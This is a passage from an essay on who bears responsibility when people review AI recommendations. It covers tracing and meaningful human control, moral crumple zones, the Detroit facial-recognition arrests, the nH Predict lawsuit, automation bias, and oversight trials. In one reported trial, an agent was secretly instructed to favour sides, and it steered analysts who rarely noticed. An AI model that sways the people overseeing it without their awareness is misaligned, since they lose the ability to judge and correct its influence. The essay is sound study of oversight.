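That reply relies on what philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is to blame for it because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea to cases that involve several people. A pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to do their duty. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be to blame for a collision they could no longer prevent. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of those people did poor work, the responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

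A nurse who took the job knowing that a quota of sixty files a day ruled out real review bears some responsibility for taking it. How much depends on what they could have said, to whom, and what they would have lost by refusing. The managers who set the quota also knew this and had more freedom to change it, so tracing responsibility back to the nurse's decision to take the job is a poor defence for the insurer.

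Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build tracing into a theory of when people have meaningful control over a machine. They developed it for autonomous weapons and began to apply it to self-driving cars. The theory has two necessary conditions.

Under the *tracking* condition, the decision-making system, including the people in it, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows how a machine can fail to track the right thing. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A system for predicting recovery could fail in the same way if its developers trained it on how long insurers had paid for past stays. Its predictions would match most of the old records, but they would reflect what insurers were willing to pay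 for rather than how long patients took to walk safely.

Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and its likely effects, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both parts of the condition. An insurer is in the same position if its engineers know about the error for patients who live alone but consider denials the nurse's responsibility, and the nurse accepts responsibility without knowing about the error. Having the nurse sign more forms would not help, because the nurse still would not know about the error.

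On this theory, being in the loop is not enough for control, and the person in control need not be the last to act. A medical director who understood the system well and accepted responsibility for it could meet the tracing condition without opening a file. The insurer might still need the nurse to meet the tracking condition, since someone has to notice that this patient has stairs at home. That is a good reason to employ a reviewer but a weaker reason to make the reviewer take the blame.

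One limit of the theory, which its creators acknowledge, is that people can have meaningful control and use it badly. An insurer that wanted to deny valid claims, and knowingly used a system that reliably did so, could meet both of the theory's conditions.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that with some machines, nobody has enough control to be responsible. Normally the manufacturer tells the operator in a manual how the machine will behave, and control passes to the operator along with responsibility. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money as a result. The manufacturer could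 not have foreseen this, and Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible. He calls this kind of case a *responsibility gap*.

Matthias dismisses the idea of closing the responsibility gap by naming a human reviewer. He calls it "the trivial solution" in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. The software was meant for places without a senior pathologist, and he adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine.

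This is too strong, because an expert can sometimes check an answer much faster than produce it, for instance if the software marks the cells it considers cancerous. But Matthias has identified a problem with the savings. If a full assessment of a rehabilitation claim takes 40 minutes and the nurse has eight, the insurer saves 32 minutes because the nurse skips most of the work that would justify holding them responsible for a full assessment.

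The number of real gaps is disputed. The philosophers Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, cited in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), argue that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. The dispute depends partly on what someone must foresee to be held responsible. The insurer cannot predict *which* patient the system will get wrong, but it can find out that the system gets about one in 200 wrong, and somebody decided to use it anyway. This answers Matthias for systems that developers test and then leave unchanged. It is less convincing for a system that keeps changing after the tests, or that fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. In those cases there may be no culprit, and it would be more honest to admit this and compensate the patient than to blame the nurse.

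### The moral crumple zone

The opposite mistake is to blame someone too readily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though the operator had limited control over it. The title compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

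One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure but then jammed open, so cooling water drained out. The backup pumps could not replace it because someone had left valves in their pipes closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

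The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

The operators had made the accident much worse. They had also overridden an automatic safety system that was working correctly, which shows that human intervention can cause harm. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission recognised systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

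Elish thinks this leaves out most of the people who had control. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and chose not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Designers had built a control room that misled its users, and regulators had neglected valve maintenance. The term "human error" usually refers to the errors of operators, not those of managers, designers or regulators.

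Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians entered certain commands quickly, while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault. The public also learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the blame. She suspects that crumple zones form most easily right after a highly publicised accident.

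Her evidence comes from a few accidents she selected, and it concerns press coverage and public opinion more than court judgments. It shows that crumple zones occur, but not how often. Her main cases also involve people controlling machines in an emergency, whereas the nurse sits in a quiet office and accepts or rejects a recommendation, so Detroit is a closer comparison.

### The Detroit arrest

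In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They accused him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, a theft he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had run a blurry image from the shop's camera through facial-recognition software, which matched it to an old driving-licence photo of Williams. Detroit investigators then put that photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had only watched the video and had never seen the thief in person.

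The police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy investigative work, and companies that supplied the technology also blamed the investigators. The investigators deserved some of the blame. The match had come with a printed warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. They could have checked where Williams had been that day, and nothing forced them to hurry more than a year after the theft. They had causal power, most of the knowledge they needed, and the self-control to use it.

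The same tests apply to the people who gave investigators the software. Craig told a public meeting in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. Anyone who knew that should have asked what a line-up adds after a computer has searched for a face resembling the thief's. A witness who has seen only the same blurry video will tend to pick the same lookalike, so the line-up is hardly an independent check. It was the department's job to realise this, even if investigators might not.

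In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. A new chief again blamed poor investigative work. In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on facial-recognition results or on a line-up that directly follows from them. The line-up rule addresses the flaw in the procedure, which blaming individual investigators had not fixed.

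### Reasons to name someone anyway

Some roles carry strict responsibility, meaning the person answers even for failures that were not their fault. A ship's captain answers for running aground even if another officer was steering, and many people find this fair. American aviation rules, which Elish quotes, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and its "final authority". It may be just as fair for a nurse to accept a role reviewing AI recommendations on the same terms.

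A named person could fairly be held responsible for an AI recommendation, as a captain is for a ship, if the terms were similar. A captain has long training, high status and command of the crew, and can refuse to leave port in a storm. The nurse cannot slow the queue or switch off the software. Elish complains that automation in aviation took over much of the pilot's control while the pilot kept all of the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example that fits the insurer better. Someone who consciously settles an important question by tossing a coin has to answer for the result and cannot blame the coin. The insurer's managers chose the software, and the medical director has the powers most like a captain's.

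Strict responsibility can justify making a captain explain an accident or give up command, but it doesn't show that the captain did anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note a similar distinction in law, where strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If an insurer wants someone to pay whatever happens, it should name itself as the responsible party, because it can spread the cost over all its customers.

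A better reason for designation is that it gives the harmed person someone to question. A patient who asks an insurer why it denied a claim may otherwise get a letter from a department. A named nurse can at least explain what they read and why they agreed with the recommendation. This is accountability rather than blame, so the objections about control don't apply. But if the nurse's honest explanation is "the system predicted four days", naming the nurse helps only if the patient can also question someone who knows how the system arrived at four. Designation may also encourage reviewers to check more carefully, but that is a separate question.

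Holding more people responsible doesn't have to reduce the blame each one bears, though others worry that it does. Damages are different, since a court can divide them among several defendants. Sterz and colleagues hold that if an overseer and the organisation using the system both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with a risk, both are responsible for it. If the claims manager hid the engineers' warning and the nurse never opened the file, each failed completely at their own duty, and neither failure makes the other less serious. Pearce's warning that shared accountability often leaves nobody accountable is really about vague duties. An insurer can avoid that problem by naming several people and stating what each must answer for.

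### How people assign blame in experiments

People who judge real cases may not reason this way. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) asked Americans eligible for jury service to assign fault after an AI system had handed control to a person. He predicted that they would blame the person too much, a tendency he calls "fumble bias".

In Avery's first experiment, 30 people read 16 reports of accidents in which a self-driving car had told its driver to take over. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, even though some reports described a driver who had received control only moments before the crash. He repeated the experiment with new participants, replacing the AI at the top of the scale with its developers and then with the company that created it. The average was 12.5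 for the developers and 15.4 for the company, so participants were not simply reluctant to blame a machine. Another 35 people gave similar answers when he asked about blame, legal liability and several kinds of causation.

Avery's second experiment is closer to human-in-the-loop oversight. He told 130 people about a court where a judge had to review each bail recommendation and was ultimately responsible for the decision, but rarely departed from the advice. In the case he described, a 26-year-old Black man faced an assault charge for which bail of $5,000 would have been more usual. The adviser recommended $40,000, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Researchers later suspected racial bias. Avery told half of the participants that the adviser was an AI system and the other half that it was a human expert.

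| Who or what advised the judge | Average fault score (0 = judge, 50 = equal, 100 = adviser) |
|---|---|
| AI system | 37.6 |
| Human expert | 46.8 |
| AI system, in a follow-up with 80 new participants | 38.3 |
| AI system, with an explanation of why handoffs are hard for people | 49.4 |

Participants assigned the judge more of the fault when the adviser was an AI system. They also thought the AI had much less moral capacity than either human, and across the experiment they assigned more fault to those they considered more morally capable. Avery suggests that they looked for the nearest party capable of doing wrong.

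The results are weaker evidence of bias than the name suggests. An average of 37.6 is about 12 points from equal fault, whereas the drivers' average was 37 points from it. Participants had also read that the judge was ultimately responsible, so they may have been right to assign the judge more fault. The best evidence for Avery's claim is the nine-point gap between the AI and human advisers, because the judge behaved identically in both versions. The explanation in the follow-up removed the imbalance in blame, but it told participants that handoffs set people up to fail, so some may have given the answer it suggested. The 2021 study of bail advice described earlier found about equal blame for humans and AI systems, which is another reason not to expect a fixed pattern.

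*In the loop, out of sync* compares different kinds of oversight. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital whose AI triage system wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. The nurse operating the system was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Participants blamed the nurse much less when out of the loop, but about equally when in and on it, although lawmakers put a lot of weight on the distinction between those two roles.

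In a second experiment, the researchers told 520 people about the same death and also varied whether the hospital had met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it had not, participants placed more blame on the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it, but no less on the nurse. This is encouraging in that it suggests people can blame those in charge without treating blame as a fixed sum. However, evidence that others designed the system badly might not protect a reviewer at all, even when it bears on what the reviewer could have known or done.

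Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how far overseers themselves feel responsible. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble, and had seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

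Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for the drone's crash than those who had more. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Restricting the options improved their decisions only when it left a single action, which is also when a human adds least. Participants could reject every action but very rarely did, perhaps because rejection would not have saved the drone.

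The participants were volunteers flying a pretend drone, so the study is weak evidence of how an experienced nurse would feel after years in the job. But it does suggest that putting two buttons on a screen may be enough to make a reviewer *feel* responsible, even if the second one does nothing. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices for this reason.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

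An American court may soon have to examine the defence that humans made every decision. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the tool is flawed and that the company used it to deny care to older patients on its Medicare Advantage plans, overriding their doctors' judgement. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states.

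UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide to planning care and maintains that clinicians, not the tool, decide on coverage under Medicare's rules and the terms of each plan. If that is true, a person with formal authority made each denial.

The plaintiffs' most important allegations are that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers enforced such a target for each patient, staff could not have approved even one extra day, and their right to disagree with the tool would have given them no real authority.

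The most widely repeated allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 20 patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so their reversal rate is weak evidence about the 9,980 denials that were not appealed.

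In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law displaced them, but let the contract claims continue. As in the Cigna case, the contract claims rely on plan documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reported on 29 September that the plaintiffs had survived a major challenge and that the company had been forced to turn over internal information. The allegations remain unproven.

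The most useful records would show how often staff departed from the predictions and what happened to them as a result. If they often approved longer stays without being punished, UnitedHealth's defence is strong. If managers punished them for it, their signatures would be poor evidence that they had decided anything. The court could still rule for the company without settling who deserves blame, because a physician may have "made" a decision in the sense the contract requires while having very little control over it.

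## Whether the reviewer catches the AI's mistakes

An insurer can give the nurse enough time, the whole file and an override that no supervisor will undo, and the patient will still go home too early if the nurse doesn't notice that the recommendation is wrong. People who check a mostly reliable machine often miss its errors, a problem that psychologists worried about long before insurers used AI.

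In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over from it. For example, a nurse who used to estimate every patient's recovery time gets much less practice once a system makes the estimates, but still has to recognise the rare estimate that is wrong.

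Mitchell and colleagues think this is now happening to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Users who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. This is a position paper that relies partly on early studies and users' own reports, so it explains how checking could get worse but gives weaker evidence of how much worse it gets.

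### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, or following automated advice with too little checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, as when the nurse signs a mistaken denial. In an error of *omission*, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not point it out. If the insurer's software normally flags patients who have fallen before but misses this one, the nurse may never check the file for a fall.

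*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the care of infectious diseases, gives medical examples of errors of commission. In one study, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another, false alerts from prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors.

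Omission is harder to study because nothing appears on the screen, but it may explain a result described in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine. Fifty professionals read mammograms with and without software that detects possible cancers. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, probably because they looked less closely where it had marked nothing.

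*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gets its clearest measurement of automation bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

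| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and no hospital would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures do not apply directly to practice. Still, so many wrong suggestions in one sitting should have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work.

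Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Researchers call a general reluctance to use advice from software *algorithm aversion*. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, it appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart scans for a dangerously narrowed valve, with and without AI guidance. None accepted the guidance consistently, and those who accepted it more generally improved more in accuracy. Two of the five improved significantly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the group's average score rose from 0.865 to 0.883, a difference that could be due to chance.

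The same reviewer can accept wrong AI advice and reject correct advice, so telling reviewers to trust AI more or to trust it less does little good. They need to trust it when it is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

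### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on how often the reviewer makes each mistake. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate is *e* without review, and with review it becomes

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

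Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than they overturn correct ones. Suppose the system recommends approval or denial in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 5% of them, and the reviewer catches 40% of its errors. The reviewer then corrects 20 errors, so review reduces the total only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 20 of the 950 correct recommendations.

| Per 1,000 cases | Reviewer wrongly reverses 3% of correct outputs | Reviewer wrongly reverses 1% |
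|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 20 |
| New errors added | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| Errors after review | 58.5 | 39.5 |

The system produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who leaves 97% of correct outputs alone will wrongly reverse about 57 of them for every 100 errors the system makes.

Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. The share is 41% in the first column and 68% in the second. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the cases turned out. A manager might take frequent overrides as proof that the nurse is paying attention, even if the nurse is making the decisions worse.

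The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. A system that is wrong once in 200 files makes six errors in the nurse's 1,200 files a month, and a nurse who catches half of them prevents three. If the nurse also wrongly reverses more than three of the 1,194 correct recommendations, the insurer would make fewer mistakes without the review.

The formula assumes that reversing a wrong answer produces the right one. If the nurse can choose any length of stay, they may correctly reject four days but then approve six for a patient who needs fourteen. The formula also counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations in the table were denials. The 20 errors caught would be wrongful denials, and the 28.5 new errors would be payments for care the patients could have managed without. The review would still be worthwhile if a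 wrongful denial were more than 1.43 times as bad as an unnecessary payment.

### Why a sensible reviewer may not read the file

We have assumed so far that the nurse tries to find errors, but the insurer may have given them little reason to. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the nurse would catch half of these errors by reading the files, and the nurse pays a penalty worth $500 for each error they miss. Reading a file then has a 1% chance of saving the nurse $500, so it is worth $5 to them. If reading it takes $10 worth of their time, they are better off signing without reading.

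As in Aghion and Tirole's model, signing is a reasonable choice here rather than a result of automation bias. The sign-off log would look the same in either case, though. A warning about over-reliance might help a biased nurse, but it would do nothing for one who has decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

The decision that is rational for the nurse can harm patients. If each missed error costs a patient $5,000, reading a file is worth $50 to patients, five times what it costs. A nurse who weighs only the penalty won't read it, because the penalty is only a tenth of the harm. But many nurses also care about patients for their own sake. A nurse who would give up more than $500 beyond the penalty to prevent a wrongful denial would still read the file.

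An insurer could instead raise the penalty above $1,000 per missed error, which would make reading worth the nurse's time. However, the penalty has to rise as the system improves. If the system were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the penalty would have to be more than $4,000, and the nurse would face a large punishment for missing something they rarely see.

Heavier blame makes the nurse try harder, but it does not by itself make the nurse better at catching errors. If the fact that would reveal the error is not in the file, *d* is zero, and the nurse gains nothing by reading the file, however large the penalty. Blame can also push the nurse toward wrongful approvals. If only wrongful denials are penalized, the nurse can avoid every penalty by approving everything. The insurer would then get more overrides, but most of them would be wrong.

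### Anthropic's trial of 50 analysts

Many AI recommendations concern matters of judgement, where a reviewer cannot simply look for errors. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial of this kind of work. Its announcement, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, describes the usual assumption that the agent writes code and gives advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 people trained in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what), who worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming.

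The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, and recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted to extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions the analysts faced, each with two defensible options.

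| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes before and after farms enrolled | Direct comparison of farms, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

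For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. This means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, which was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

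The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what the agent favoured, a difference that could plausibly have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.069). The agent may have had more influence through the earlier decisions. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the sides assigned to the agent on the first four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, each decision could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold.

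Few analysts credited the agent. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They still recalled most of their decisions accurately. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, adds that none of them suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

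The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, because someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will give reasons and need not say who first suggested them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But other professionals also fail to notice what influences them. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students false asking prices for houses. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it, while the agents mostly insisted they had used their professional judgement.

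Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the trial did not measure automation bias in the usual sense. The analysts with an agent seem to have done better work than those without one. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. Analysts with the agent also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes rather than 90. But the comparison group had only 11 people, so 55% is six analyses. They had also chosen not to use the AI, as 新智元 notes, and may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation. The flaw rates are therefore much weaker evidence than the 86%, which comes from random assignment.

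If the difference in quality is real, it makes oversight harder to assess. A manager checking for mistakes would find fewer in the analyses done with the agent and could conclude that the collaboration was working well, without seeing that a coin flip had chosen the measure of productivity. Turner makes a similar point, that an analysis can look sound while relying on judgement calls its author barely considered.

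The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might disagree. The analysts didn't ask it for much more, and on 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. Still, neither experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably changed how far the analysts followed the agent, according to IT之家.

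An ordinary agent isn't assigned a side by coin flip, but it can still have preferences. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations used the same model, their analysts could all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The insurer's nurse faces judgement calls too. A patient could count as ready to go home when they can walk ten metres, or only when they can climb the stairs to their bedroom. If the system's developers chose the first definition, its prediction of four days might be accurate by that definition. The nurse could check it against the file, find nothing wrong, and never ask whether walking ten metres was the right thing to predict.

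### The heart-sound trial

An AI system that has worked well can also start to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice. They call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

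Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been right 96% of the time in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that they got steadily worse. The system classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

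Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Requiring people to answer first, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*, should make them think about the case for themselves so that the AI's advice does not anchor them.

Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so each correct answer was an override, and 58% is also the share of errors they caught. This is higher than the 40% in the calculation above, but participants reached it only when the system was wrong every time.

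The first block shows the opposite problem. The system was right on about 90% of the recordings and the participants on about 81%, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Even if they missed all of the system's errors, they must have rejected more than 9% of its correct recommendations, and if they caught some errors, they must have rejected even more.

In the other three blocks, participants did better than the AI, so they were not just copying it, but they did worse than people working without it. This comparison comes from the group that classified first, before seeing any advice. That group's initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment. As the AI got worse, its advice led participants to abandon correct answers they had already given.

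Cognitive forcing did not help. The two groups did about equally well overall, and in the last block the group that classified first got only 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, this gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but better evidence that the technique cannot be relied on to protect patients from a failing AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI. Participants lost confidence in their first answers before they lost trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate.

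After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the last block, the system answered every yes-or-no question wrong, so anyone who knew this could have scored 100% by reversing its answers.

Real malfunctions are usually subtler than a fall from 90% to zero over 40 recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed, and the mismatched pictures make it unclear what caused the poor results in the last block. The participants also had no patient to examine and little other information. A doctor with a patient might have caught more of the errors, but would also have been busier. The trial is decent evidence that people who judge one case at a time can miss a decline in the system's overall performance. A hospital or developer that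 monitors many cases has a better chance of noticing it.

Doctors may keep trusting an AI even after seeing results that contradict it. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments on a fictitious disease by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues. An AI system had wrongly sorted patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not, and doctors then saw the patients' results. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective for the patients whom the AI had labelled sensitive. In the second, the treatment did nothing, and the doctors made the same mistake. Viñas thinks the effect of the AI's labels may be weaker in real practice, especially in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment. A nurse who reviews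 claims may have less evidence than these doctors did, because the nurse does not see what happens to patients who go home too early.

### When people and AI do better together

Many studies find that people do better with AI than without it, although these experiments might suggest that review is usually pointless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* examined 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that most reported benefits for teams of humans and AI. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare these teams with different baselines.

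*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is better than the person, the person can do better than they would unaided simply by always following the AI, which leaves it unclear why a person should be involved, apart from ethical and legal reasons. For a reviewer to improve the decisions, the person and the AI together must beat the AI alone. To justify using the AI as well, they must also beat the person alone. Researchers call doing both *complementarity*.

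Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Epocrates notes that pairing people with AI did improve results when the people had outperformed the AI. This makes sense, because someone who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at judging when to ignore it.

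Vaccaro and colleagues averaged results from very different tasks, and their search ended in mid-2023, so the average largely excludes today's language models. Many of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A nurse might learn this over several years, but only by finding out which of their decisions had been wrong, and Viñas's experiments give reason to doubt that the nurse would draw the right lessons.

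A later review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion about medicine. It analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician using AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they made an initial judgement first. This fits the heart-sound trial and counts against the popular advice to make reviewers decide before they see the recommendation, though deciding first may still have other advantages, such as keeping reviewers' skills in use.

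Results with language models are also mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a model did not always outperform the model alone. The models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of them still contained factual errors. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

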